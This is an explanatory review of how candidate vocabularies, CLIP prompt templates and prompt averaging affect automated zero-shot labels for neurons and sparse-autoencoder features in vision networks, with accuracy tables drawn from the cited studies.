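# How Vocabulary and Prompt Wording Affect Zero-Shot Concept Labels for Neurons and Features

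## What is a zero-shot concept label, and which choices produce it?

A zero-shot concept label is a word or short phrase that an automated method gives to one internal part of a neural network to describe what that part responds to. The part is often a neuron, a single unit or channel that produces a number, its activation, for every input. It can also be a feature, a direction in the network's internal activations. Researchers mostly find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. "Zero-shot" means that the method has had no training examples of correctly named neurons and relies on a general-purpose model for knowledge of words and pictures. Researchers want such labels because a vision network has thousands of neurons, too many to inspect by hand.

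To name a neuron in an image network, a researcher runs a collection of images through the network and looks at those that activate the neuron most. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) does this for neuron 453 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18, a common type of image network, trained here to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. The paper shows the neuron's top five images beside labels from three automated methods: "chevrolet", "car" and "vehicles". These labels are compatible, since every Chevrolet is a car and every car is a vehicle, but they imply different behaviour. The neuron should also fire for a bus if "vehicles" is right, and should not fire for a Toyota if "chevrolet" is right.

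### How CLIP matches images and words

Many labelling methods rely on CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts. Each turns its input into a vector, called an embedding, and both kinds of vector lie in the same space. The closeness of two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity:

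cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. CLIP was trained on batches of N image-text pairs, where N was 32,768. Training raised the cosine similarity of the N matching pairs in each batch and lowered that of the N² − N mismatched ones, so the vector for a picture of a dog ended up near the vectors for sentences people write about pictures of dogs.

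This arrangement makes it possible to classify images without further training. The user inserts each class name into a template sentence and computes the sentence's text embedding. CLIP then embeds the image, and the predicted class is the one whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. The text embeddings work as the weights of a linear classifier, so rewording a class name changes the classifier. The procedure always chooses from the supplied names, so it will label a photograph of a teapot "dog" or "cat" if those are the only options.

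Radford and colleagues used a template for two reasons. Most texts in the training data were full sentences, so a bare word is an unusual input. A bare word can also be ambiguous. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, includes both construction cranes and the birds, and a dataset of pets includes the class "boxer", which could also mean an athlete. Their default template was "A photo of a {label}.", which does little to clarify "crane" because people photograph both kinds. For the pets, they extended it to "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet." They also tried putting each name into several templates, such as "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}", and averaging the resulting vectors, a method called prompt averaging or prompt ensembling. Each class still has a single vector, so classification takes no more computation than before. Templates and averaging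 both usually raised accuracy.

### From naming an image to naming a neuron

A neuron is not an image and has no embedding of its own, so a labelling method needs a stand-in. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, set out the simplest version before improving on it. Record the neuron's activation on a set of probe images, keep the K images with the highest activations, and average their embeddings φ(x₁), …, φ(x_K) into one vector v. Then score every candidate text t against that vector and take the highest:

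v = (φ(x₁) + … + φ(x_K)) / K,  score(t) = v · φ(t)

Because v contains whatever the top images have in common, the label can be wrong. If the probe images often show cats sitting in cartons, a neuron that responds to cartons may be labeled "cat". Similarly, a spiderweb neuron may be labeled "spider".

Other methods compare the neuron with each candidate image by image and do without an average. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a formula that covers most of the field:

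label = argmax over c in C of sim(f, c)

Here f is the neuron, treated as a function from an image to an activation. A concept c is a function from an image to the probability that the concept is present. C is the candidate vocabulary, and sim is some measure of how well f and c agree. Nobody can evaluate f and c on all possible images, so in practice sim is estimated from the probe images. The same formula applies if f is an SAE feature.

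For a method that uses CLIP, this one line conceals at least six choices:

- the candidate vocabulary C, for example the 20,000 most common English words, which Oikarinen and Weng used in most of their experiments;
- the template around each word, or the decision to use none;
- whether to average over several templates;
- the probe images;
- the similarity function sim;
- the image-text model, which may be CLIP, a later relative such as SigLIP, or a specialist model like the one that Bouanani and colleagues used for skin lesions.

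The formula has no symbol for the template or the averaging because both are part of computing c. In a CLIP-based method, c for an image comes from the similarity between the image's embedding and the word's embedding, and the word's embedding depends on the sentence around it.

Some of these choices have very large effects. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the output neurons of a network trained on ImageNet, where the right name for each neuron is known, using the 1,000 class names as the vocabulary throughout. With cosine similarity between the neuron's activations and CLIP's scores for each word, 15.9% of the neurons received exactly the right name. With the function they recommend, which concentrates on the images that activate the neuron most, 95.0% did. Keeping that function but replacing the ImageNet probe images with CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures from different categories, lowered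 the figure to 46.2%. The result of an experiment on word lists or templates may therefore not hold when the other choices change.

### Three families of labelling method

The oldest family matches neurons to image regions that people have marked by hand. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, combined five existing collections into a dataset called Broden. It covers 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, and smaller numbers of textures, materials and colours, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. For each neuron the method finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations. It marks the regions above that level (M) and compares them with the annotated regions for a concept (L), over the whole dataset:

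IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The score is called intersection over union. If M and L each cover 100 pixels and share 10 of them, it is 10/190, or about 0.05. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for any concept that scored above 0.04, so this one would pass, and they kept the highest-scoring concept as the neuron's label. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained. Even in the best-scoring network, only a small fraction of neurons pass it. Bau and colleagues had already reported that other thresholds leave the ranking of networks unchanged. For an individual label, the threshold matters less than the concept list, because the threshold determines only whether the neuron gets a label, and the label itself has to come from Broden.

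A neuron that matches a concept absent from Broden will score badly however clear the concept is. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the vocabulary in the longer version of their paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), and their test with human raters shows the effect. Among neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of one network but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of the labels written by people. Bau and colleagues attribute the 37% figure to Broden's colours and textures, which provide a good name for only a minority of neurons in the first layer.

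A second family of methods uses CLIP instead of hand-drawn regions, so the probe images need no annotation and any list of words can serve as the vocabulary. Oikarinen and Weng labelled five layers of a network in under four minutes, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection. However, their method ignores where in the image the neuron fires, and it works well only for images and concepts that CLIP handles well. In this family, the vocabulary, the template and averaging all directly affect the score.

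In the remaining family of methods, a model writes the label. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, collected human descriptions of 20,000 neurons and trained a captioning model, MILAN, to produce similar descriptions from the 15 images that most activate a neuron. Because MILAN is trained on descriptions of neurons, it is not strictly zero-shot. Its labels can describe things that a word list would miss, such as a neuron's response to grass only when animals are nearby. They can also be incomplete. The label for a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

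Later methods in this family need no such training. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, caption each top image, have a language model condense the captions into five candidate labels, and generate ten pictures for each candidate. They choose among the five mainly by how strongly the neuron responds to those pictures. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, repeat this process in a loop, giving a language model the scores so far and having it propose another concept. For one neuron, the starting vocabulary of ImageNet class names gave "pool table", while the loop produced "weightlifting", which activated the neuron more strongly. On average, about a quarter of the final concepts were missing from predefined vocabularies. The method still picks the best label from a list of candidates, although a model has written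 most of them, and it still uses a template, giving the image generator each candidate in a sentence that begins "A realistic photo of a".

### Changed, worse and misleading labels

Suppose a researcher switches word lists, and one neuron's label changes from "dog" to "puppy" while another's changes from "dog" to "grass". A count of changed labels treats both cases the same. The count measures stability, which is how often a label stays the same when someone changes a choice that should not matter. To tell whether a new label is worse, the researcher has to measure faithfulness, which is how well the label predicts when the neuron is active.

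Faithfulness depends on the measure. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A hypothetical "pets" neuron is active for the first three.

| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label (recall) | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron (precision) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
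| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, the label "animal" can score as well as "pet" on recall, and "cat" can score as well as "pet" on precision. Someone who checks only whether a label fits the top images is measuring recall, so they will miss a label that is too general. Oikarinen and colleagues think that most real failures are labels that are either too general or too specific.

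A label may also mislead a reader into drawing a wrong conclusion. Whether it does depends on what the reader wants to know. The difference between "chevrolet" and "car" matters to someone checking whether a scene classifier has learned to recognise car brands, but not to someone sorting neurons into objects and textures. Bau and colleagues report a neuron that their method called "crosswalk" and a human annotator called "horizontal lines". Both names may suit the top images, but only the human's would lead a reader to expect a response to window blinds. Yan and colleagues describe a more serious, hypothetical case in which a model predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays and a neuron labelled "lung opacity" responds to markings specific to one hospital. A clinician who trusted that label would mistake a flaw in the model for medical evidence, even if the label were stable.

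### How far evidence from classification applies to neurons

Most measurements of the effects of templates and averaging come from image classification and apply only partly to neuron labels. The effects on text embeddings are the same in both tasks. If a template moves the embedding of "crane" closer to those of bird names, it does so whether the embedding is then used to classify a photograph or label a neuron.

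Labelling a hidden neuron differs from classifying images in other respects. A classification dataset comes with a list of classes and a correct answer for every image, so a researcher can try several templates and keep the one that scores best. The researcher also knows the subject, and so can add "a type of pet" to the template. Nobody knows beforehand whether a hidden neuron responds to a pet, a texture or a camera angle, and a template that helps with one may hurt with another. ImageNet's classes are also meant to be distinct, whereas a list of 20,000 common words contains many near-synonyms, and a small shift in the embeddings could easily swap one for another without much consequence. Yan and colleagues describe labelling as roughly the inverse of machine learning. Training looks for a network that matches a concept people supply, while labelling looks for a concept that matches an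 existing network, and there may be no word for that concept.

Output neurons are a useful middle case because each one has a class name, so a label for it can be right or wrong. But training pushes only the output neurons, not the hidden ones, towards named classes. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) notes that hidden layers have no known ground truth. In its comparison, two methods gave one neuron the identical label, while the labels from all four methods differed widely for another neuron. Asking people to describe a neuron's top images only partly makes up for the lack of ground truth, since those images come from the extreme end of its activations and may not represent how it behaves on other images.

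## How much do templates and averaging change what CLIP recognises?

Image classification datasets have correct labels, which hidden neurons lack, so researchers can measure how a change of wording affects accuracy. On ImageNet, using a good template or averaging several usually raises the accuracy of CLIP and its successors by one to five percentage points over bare class names. A poor template can lower it by several points. On three specialised datasets, a change of template raised one model's average accuracy from 3% to 42%.

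### The original measurements

Radford and colleagues' 2021 paper introducing CLIP compared bare class names with templates and averaging on 36 datasets. Together, templates and averaging raised accuracy by almost 5 points on average, about as much as using four times more computation with bare names. On ImageNet, the template "A photo of a {label}." added 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5.

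The CLIP paper attributes the gains from prompt templates to the ambiguity of bare names and to CLIP's training on full sentences, but ambiguity cannot explain all of them. On datasets that require reading words or numbers in an image, putting quotation marks around the text improved accuracy. Quotation marks do not clarify a word's meaning, but people may well use them when captioning a picture of a sign.

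How much of the gain comes from a single template rather than from averaging varies with the model. *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision–Language Model Adaptation* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives ImageNet scores for ViT-B/16, a smaller version of CLIP than the one behind most of the 2021 results. The model scores 64.18% with bare names, 66.92% with the default template and 68.57% with the average of 80 templates. The total gain of 4.4 points is close to the 4.8 that Radford and colleagues found, but here most of it comes from the single template.

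### Seven templates on a newer model

*Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed recent measurements. The researchers tested a large version of SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP, on ImageNet's validation images with seven standard templates and three sets of class names. The first set is ImageNet's original names, which come from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. The second is OpenAI's rewrite of those names for use with CLIP, and the third is a later revision of OpenAI's list by other researchers. In the table below, every row with a template uses the third set.

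| Text for each class | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| bare name, WordNet | 81.08 |
| bare name, OpenAI | 83.48 |
| bare name, revised OpenAI | 83.38 |
| itap of a {name} | 84.53 |
| a bad photo of the {name} | 83.97 |
| a photo of the large {name} | 82.32 |
| a photo of the small {name} | 81.75 |
| art of the {name} | 81.35 |
| a {name} in a video game | 80.01 |
| a origami {name} | 79.94 |
| average of the seven templates | 85.03 |
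| average of the seven templates and the bare name | 85.09 |

("Itap" is internet shorthand for "I took a picture".)

The best and worst templates are 4.6 points apart. Five of the seven did worse than the bare name, so putting the name in a sentence doesn't always help, even though CLIP learned from sentences. Some of the losses make sense because ImageNet consists of photographs, few of which show origami or video games. The one-point loss from "a photo of the large" is harder to explain.

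Averaging the seven embeddings gave higher accuracy than any single template. It beat the best template by only half a point, but the templates score about 82.0% on average when used singly, so picking one at random would be expected to give accuracy three points lower than averaging. Averaging is therefore most useful to people who don't know in advance which template is good. Volkov and colleagues report that including the origami, art and video-game templates in the average improved accuracy despite their low individual scores, perhaps because they suit a few unusual images.

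A simple model suggests another reason. Suppose that the embedding of class c in template i is a sum of three parts:

t(i, c) = a(i) + b(c) + e(i, c)

Here a(i) is what the template contributes to every class, b(c) is what the class name contributes in every template, and e(i, c) is whatever is specific to that combination. Since a(i) raises or lowers the scores of all classes equally, switching templates can change the highest-scoring class only through e(i, c). If the e(i, c) terms point in different directions for different templates, they partly cancel in the average, while b(c) remains. Real embeddings need not split up this neatly, but under this model a template that fits hardly any of the images can still be useful in an average.

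Class names mattered more than templates in this experiment. With no template, replacing WordNet's names with OpenAI's added 2.4 points. Averaging the seven templates then added another 1.5, raising the score to 85.01%. Scores for OpenAI's list and its revision never differed by more than about a tenth of a point.

When Volkov and colleagues switched from bare WordNet names to OpenAI's names with averaged templates, the accuracy of the largest original CLIP model rose from 69.84% to 77.01%, a gain of 7.2 points. The same change raised accuracy by 3.9 points for SigLIP 2 and 3.5 points for OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. These gains combine the effects of names and templates. They suggest that newer models depend less on wording, although every model in the comparison gained at least 2.8 points.

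Errors in ImageNet's labels do not explain the differences between templates. About a fifth of the labels have some problem, so Volkov and colleagues repeated the test on a cleaner subset that excludes images whose labels annotators disagreed about. Accuracy was higher throughout, but single templates still ranged from 88.13% to 92.44%, and the average of seven was again more accurate than any of them, at 92.88%.

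A template may mainly change the position of each class vector. *DEFTS* (2026) compared bare names, "a photo of a {class}" and a set of hand-written templates in two tests. In ordinary zero-shot classification, accuracy rose steadily as the templates improved. In the other test, the researchers projected image embeddings into the space that the text embeddings span, averaged the labelled images of each class there, and assigned each test image to the nearest average. Templates made much less difference to this result. So even the bare names span a space in which images of different classes are separated, but the vector for a name may be in the wrong place within that space, and a better template moves it closer to the images of its class.

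*Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (2025) found that templates raised overall accuracy but caused errors on some images that CLIP had classified correctly from the bare name. It links these changes to how similar an image is to the template. CLIP may therefore label many images differently under two templates with equal accuracy.

### What a perfect choice of template would gain

No single template is best for every class. Volkov and colleagues calculated how much accuracy a perfect choice of template could achieve in two ways, which they call oracles because both use the correct answers. The class-level oracle uses, for each class, the template that recognised the most validation images of that class. This raises SigLIP 2's accuracy from 85.1% to 89.96%. The image-level oracle chooses a template for each image, so an image counts as recognised if any template leads to the right class. It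 reaches 91.96%.

These figures are upper limits on the gain from switching between these templates' predictions. Nobody can use the oracles on new, unlabelled images, because choosing the best template for an image's class requires already knowing that class. The image-level oracle also requires the correct answer for every image.

The ceilings are also probably too high, because a classifier with several attempts at each image will sometimes be right by luck. Volkov and colleagues ran the same kind of calculation on a method that uses no text. It finds the k labelled images most similar to a new one and assigns the most common class among them. Accuracy was 86.61% with the best fixed k, 88.65% when k was chosen separately for each class, and 91.38% when it was chosen for each image. Using the correct answers to choose k for each image therefore gained almost five points, even though k has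 nothing to do with language. The 91.96% is thus not good evidence that there is a right sentence for nearly every photograph.

A template can also score well by matching wrong labels, as the class "polecat" shows. With the template "a origami {name}", SigLIP 2 put 84% of the images labelled "polecat" in that class, compared with 52% for the next-best template. ImageNet has no pictures of origami polecats, and only 32% of the images in this class are correctly labelled. A model that called every real polecat a polecat, and nothing else, would therefore score 32%. At least 52 of the 84 percentage points must come from pictures of something else. Perhaps the word "origami" happened to move the class vector towards whatever those pictures show.

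Volkov and colleagues noticed that unexpected templates tended to do well on badly labelled classes. These cases all count as successes for the oracles. The oracles' error rates are well below the error rate of ImageNet's labels, which is only possible if some of their "correct" answers reproduce wrong labels. Tuning a template on a labelled dataset carries the same risk on a smaller scale.

In *CARPRT*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) present a usable method similar to the class-level oracle. It gives each template a different weight for each class, because "an aerial view of" suits an airport but not an apple. They first checked the idea on a dataset of flower photographs, using the true labels, and found that the best weights varied by class and improved accuracy.

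Their actual method needs only unlabelled images. CLIP scores each image against every combination of template and class name, and the best-scoring combination gives the image a provisional class. The better a template matches the images provisionally assigned to a class, the more weight it gets for that class. On ten specialised datasets and ImageNet, this did better than both equal weights and weights shared by all classes. But the weights depend on CLIP's guesses, so if CLIP regularly confuses one class with another, the weights for that class will be fitted partly to the wrong images.

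### Averaging embeddings or averaging scores

So far, "averaging" has meant taking the mean of several text embeddings. A researcher could instead compare the image with each sentence separately and average the resulting scores. Let x be the image embedding and t(1, c), …, t(n, c) the embeddings of class c in n templates, all scaled to length 1. Averaging the embeddings gives:

m(c) = (t(1, c) + … + t(n, c)) / n,  score(c) = cos(x, m(c)) = (x · m(c)) / ‖m(c)‖

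Averaging the scores gives:

score(c) = (x · t(1, c) + … + x · t(n, c)) / n = x · m(c)

The formulas differ only in that averaging embeddings divides by ‖m(c)‖, the length of the mean vector. That length is 1 if all the sentences for a class have the same embedding, and it shrinks as the embeddings spread out. Averaging scores therefore puts a class with widely spread embeddings at a disadvantage, and dividing by the length removes that disadvantage.

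Suppose the mean vectors for "crane" and "heron" have lengths 0.95 and 0.90, and an image's averaged scores are 0.285 for "crane" and 0.279 for "heron". The higher score gives the label "crane". Dividing each score by the length of its mean vector gives 0.300 for "crane" and 0.310 for "heron", which changes the label to "heron".

Radford and colleagues averaged embeddings so that each class would still need only one vector. They mention averaging probabilities as an alternative, which means first converting each template's scores into probabilities across all the classes. Because this conversion is not linear, no single vector per class can reproduce the result.

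Two papers have measured the difference between averaging embeddings and averaging scores. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (Liang and Davis, 2025) used a large CLIP model on five datasets, and Chen and colleagues used the smaller ViT-B/16 on three. In both papers, a language model wrote the sentences.

| Dataset | Source | Averaged embeddings (%) | Averaged scores (%) |
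|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Liang and Davis | 77.46 | 77.19 |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | Liang and Davis | 79.76 | 76.79 |
| SUN-324 (scenes) | Liang and Davis | 75.23 | 74.07 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | Liang and Davis | 91.07 | 91.30 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | Liang and Davis | 65.77 | 66.05 |
| ImageNet | Chen and colleagues | 69.69 | 69.95 |
| DTD (textures) | Chen and colleagues | 54.61 | 56.28 |
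| EuroSAT (satellite images) | Chen and colleagues | 53.86 | 55.10 |

Neither method is reliably better. On ImageNet, a different method scores higher in each of the two papers, and the margin is under 0.3 points in both. The largest difference is on human actions, where averaging embeddings is 3 points ahead. The choice should matter less for hand-written templates shared by all classes than for sentences from a language model, which vary from class to class, because shared templates probably spread the embeddings of each class to a similar degree.

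Chen and colleagues argue that averaging scores is better because the images of a class form several clusters, and a mean vector may lie between them and match none of them well. Some dog breeds, for example, often appear near water, and CLIP's image embeddings reflect the background as well as the dog. These clusters may be a good reason to fine-tune a separate vector for each sentence, as they go on to do, but they do not explain the gains in the table, which were measured before any fine-tuning. As the formulas show, averaging plain cosine scores also compares the image with one vector per class, m(c), so it handles the clusters no better.

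Another option is to assign each image to the class of the single sentence it matches best. Volkov and colleagues tried this with the seven templates and the bare name, which together give 8,000 sentences for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 83.87%, compared with 85.09% for the averaged embeddings. Taking a vote among the 11 closest sentences raised it to 84.44%, still lower than averaging.

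### Specialised datasets and reversed rankings

A few points on ImageNet may seem unimportant, but they can exceed the differences between the models that researchers want to compare. Mahmood, Rueda-Toicen and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper3-CLIP*, give a dramatic example. They compared their own model, Hyper3-CLIP, with two earlier relatives of CLIP, HyCoCLIP and UNCHA, on 16 datasets. For three of these, the usual evaluation had short templates that look like tags on a photo-sharing site:

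- for food, "food : {}." and "food porn : {}.";
- for birds, "bird pics : {}.", "birding : {}.", "birds : {}." and "bird photography : {}.";
- for flowers, "flowers : {}."

They tested the three datasets again with "a photo of a {}." and left the other 13 unchanged.

| Model | Three datasets, tag templates (%) | Three datasets, photo template (%) | All 16, tag templates (%) | All 16, photo template (%) |
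|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyCoCLIP | 33.09 | 35.90 | 44.82 | 45.33 |
| UNCHA | 33.90 | 37.86 | 46.69 | 47.41 |
| Hyper3-CLIP | 3.26 | 42.11 | 40.55 | 47.84 |

Hyper3-CLIP comes last by a wide margin with the tag templates and recognises almost nothing on the three datasets, but it comes first with the photo template, both on those datasets and overall. Its overall lead over UNCHA is 0.4 points, while changing the template moved its average by 7.3. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that the model handles short tags badly because it was trained on phrases of several words.

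They had an interest in the outcome, since the photo template ranks their own model first and they use it for these datasets in their main comparison. But they published both sets of results, and the photo template also improved the two competitors' results. They tested only datasets they already knew to be sensitive, so the experiment cannot show how often rankings would reverse on ordinary datasets.

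Results from medical imaging are mixed. *MedP-CLIP* (2026) reports that the template considerably affects a medical image-text model's accuracy, and that the best template for one dataset or type of scan may do poorly on another. Averaging gave steadier results but did not always match the best single template. *Ultrasound Vision-Language Alignment via Contrastive Learning* (2026) found only modest differences between one fixed template, the mean of ten embeddings and the highest of ten scores. Each template named both the tissue and the condition. Perhaps the wording mattered little because the templates all contained the same medical information, whereas "food porn" and "a photo of a" have very different associations.

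### Reporting a range of results

If a result depends on the template, researchers can report how it varies over many templates. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Disease-Centric Vision-Language Foundation Model for Precision Oncology in Kidney Cancer* for RenalCLIP, a model trained on kidney CT scans and radiologists' reports. One of its tasks is to tell malignant masses from benign ones. The researchers wrote 20 templates, such as "A soft tissue mass that is {...} is visible in the kidney.", and five wordings for each class. This gives 100 sentences per class, or 10,000 possible pairs of a benign and a malignant sentence.

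They evaluated the model in two ways. First, they scored an image for a class by its highest similarity to any of the 100 sentences. Second, they drew one sentence at random for each class, tested that pair on all the patients, and repeated the draw, for example 1,000 times, reporting the mean and a 95% interval. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen malignant case gets a higher malignancy score than a randomly chosen benign one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

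The interval from the random draws describes uncertainty about wording. Every draw uses the same patients, so a second interval is needed to show how much the result would change with other patients. The draws also vary the template and the class name together, so a wide interval would show that the model is sensitive to phrasing but not whether the template or the medical term was responsible.

RenalCLIP did better than two other medical image-text models under both methods, so that result does not depend on one favourable sentence. On a public set of scans, using the highest similarity, its AUC for malignancy was 0.730, against 0.664 and 0.605 for the other two. The ranking of RenalCLIP's own versions did change with the method, which a test with a single hand-picked sentence per class could not have shown. The full model, with extra training for both its image and text encoders, was best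 when the researchers took the highest similarity. When they drew sentences at random, a version with extra training only for the image encoder was slightly better. Tao and colleagues suggest that specialised training on medical text may have made the model more sensitive to phrasing.

A check that needs less computation is to repeat the whole analysis with one other reasonable template. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), a study of CLIP's classification errors on ten datasets, used "a photo of a {class name}." for five of them and specially written templates for the rest. Its appendix repeats the results with the generic template on all ten, and all the conclusions hold. Testing one other template gives weaker evidence than a distribution over 100 sentences, but it would have been enough to reveal the reversal in the Hyper3-CLIP comparison.

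Many papers examine the effect of templates less thoroughly. *ProCAP* (2026), for example, presents a method for learning better prompts but lists only two representative templates for each of 11 datasets and leaves a systematic study of template sensitivity to future work. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of any difference in accuracy would remain with other templates.

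## Do better names and longer descriptions help because of what they say?

A template is the same for every class, so only the words in its slot can distinguish one class from another. Better words there can raise CLIP's accuracy far more than a better template does. For broad class names, better words help largely because they describe the images better. But much of the gain from the long descriptions that language models write comes from something else, since random words produce almost the same gain.

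### Ambiguous and unfamiliar names

ImageNet's class "nail" contains the metal kind, but CLIP associated the word with fingernails, so OpenAI's list of names has "metal nail" instead. *CLIP Model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (Thengane, Khan and colleagues, 2022) compared three lists of names in the template "a photo of a {}." ImageNet's default names gave 64.44% accuracy, OpenAI's names 66.58%, and the first synonym for each class 63.97%. Switching to a synonym lowered accuracy by about half a point, while removing ambiguities raised it by about two, close to the gain Volkov and colleagues found with SigLIP 2.

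A category word can also clarify an ambiguous class name. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) gave the language model GPT-3 a dataset's class names and asked what the classes had in common. They then put the answer into the prompt template, as in "A photo of a breed: a boxer." On satellite images, where the classes have vague names such as "Industrial", adding "land use" raised accuracy from 40.78% to 48.86%.

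They then swapped the category words between datasets. On pet photographs, "breed" gave 86.73% accuracy, while the four wrong words gave between 79.91% and 83.65%, all lower than the 85.06% with no category word, so the meaning clearly matters there. On satellite images, however, "food" gave 47.81%, nearly as high as "land use". A sensible word may therefore improve accuracy for reasons other than its meaning.

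Some wording may help because the model saw it often in training, rather than because of what it says. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) estimated how often each class occurs in LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs used to train versions of OpenCLIP. ChatGPT listed synonyms for each class, and a text search found the captions containing them. A second language model discarded captions that used the word in another sense, such as "tiger shark" for "tiger". Classes that were rare in the captions tended to have low accuracy. CLIP recognises up to 80% of ImageNet's images overall but under 10% of those in the class "night snake".

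Parashar and colleagues then replaced each class name with its most frequent synonym. For example, "cash machine" became "ATM", which is ten times as common in LAION-400M. Across nine datasets, this did better than both hand-written templates and descriptions from a language model. "ATM" gives no information about the object that "cash machine" doesn't, so the gain must come from how well the model has learned each word. Renaming can do little for the night snake, because all of its names are rare.

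Synonyms also need checking. For "tiger", ChatGPT suggested "big cat", which is easy to confuse with ImageNet's "tabby cat". Parashar and colleagues found it crucial to keep only synonyms whose text embeddings were closer to their own class name than to any other. *VIP* (2026), which presents a method for labelling image regions, notes that "people" is more common in captions than the benchmark's "person", but that simply adding a language model's aliases to each name does not reliably solve this problem.

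### Names that are too broad

CIFAR20, a dataset of small pictures, has a class called "large man-made outdoor things", which includes bridges, roads, castles and skyscrapers. Few people would write that phrase in a caption. Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLS*, deal with such names in four steps:

1. Replace each class with a list of subclasses, taken from an existing hierarchy or from GPT-3, which they ask for ten types of the class.
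2. Have CLIP compute a probability for every subclass of every class, and separately for each of the original classes.
3. Multiply the probability of each subclass by that of its parent class.
4. Find the subclass with the highest product and report its parent.

Suppose CLIP gives a picture of a castle a probability of 0.45 for "wardrobe" and 0.40 for "castle", but 0.3 for "household furniture" and 0.6 for "large man-made outdoor things". Multiplying each subclass's probability by that of its original class gives 0.135 for "wardrobe" and 0.24 for "castle", so the method reports the outdoor class. Including the probabilities for the original names can therefore correct a mistake among the subclasses.

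The results depend heavily on where the subclasses come from:

| Dataset | Original names (%) | True subclasses (%) | GPT-3's subclasses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR20 | 59.6 | 85.3 | 65.0 |
| ObjectNet (household objects) | 53.1 | 85.3 | 53.5 |
| Entity13 (broad groups of ImageNet classes) | 77.5 | 92.6 | 78.1 |
| Fruits-360 | 58.8 | 59.2 | 60.1 |
| Food-101 | 93.9 | none available | 93.8 |
| OfficeHome (office and household objects) | 88.8 | none available | 88.8 |

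On the seven datasets with known subclasses, the average rises from 70.0% to 85.1% with the true subclass names but only to 71.7% with names from GPT-3. Both lists give each class several names, so the number of names cannot explain the 13-point difference, and what the names refer to must matter.

GPT-3's lists probably do worse because they miss subclasses that are in the images. Extra subclasses do little harm, since accuracy fell by only about one to two points when Novack and colleagues added ImageNet subclasses that did not occur in the dataset. GPT-3 also sometimes picks the wrong sense of a word, or lists adjectives such as "red" and "green" as types of apple. Its subclasses raised average accuracy over all 15 datasets from 73.28% to 74.49% with the multiplication step, but lowered it to 71.61% without that step. Liang and Davis object that asking for the same number of subclasses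 for every class does not suit real hierarchies, which are often lopsided. But Novack and colleagues tried numbers from 1 to 50 and found little consistent difference.

The method helps little when names are already specific, as in Food-101. When Novack and colleagues grouped ImageNet's images under the broadest headings of its hierarchy, using the true subclasses raised accuracy from 67.43% to 97.08%. Near the bottom of the hierarchy, where 96% of the classes had no subclasses, the gain was two points.

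### Descriptions written by a language model

A researcher can also keep the class name and add a description to it. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3 which visual features help to recognise each class in a photo. For a tiger, these might include stripes and claws. They turned each feature into a phrase such as "tiger, which has stripes" and averaged the scores of each class's phrases, not their embeddings. With ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 58.46% to 62.97%. Larger versions gained three to four points.

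The method was also meant to explain each decision. Because the score is an average, a user can look up which sentences raised it. In one example, CLIP wrongly labeled an airliner as an albatross, while the new method rejected "albatross" because the sentences about bird features scored low. Users can also edit the list. GPT-3's description of a wedding had the groom in a tuxedo, and adding other traditional clothing, such as a kimono, improved accuracy on weddings from other cultures.

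Descriptions can work even when CLIP has never learned the name. Menon and Vondrick added a few pictures of the word game Wordle, which became popular after CLIP's training, to ImageNet's validation images. None of these pictures were among the ten best matches when they searched by name, but all of them were when they searched by description. This is good evidence that some descriptions help because of what they say, although the test used very few Wordle images.

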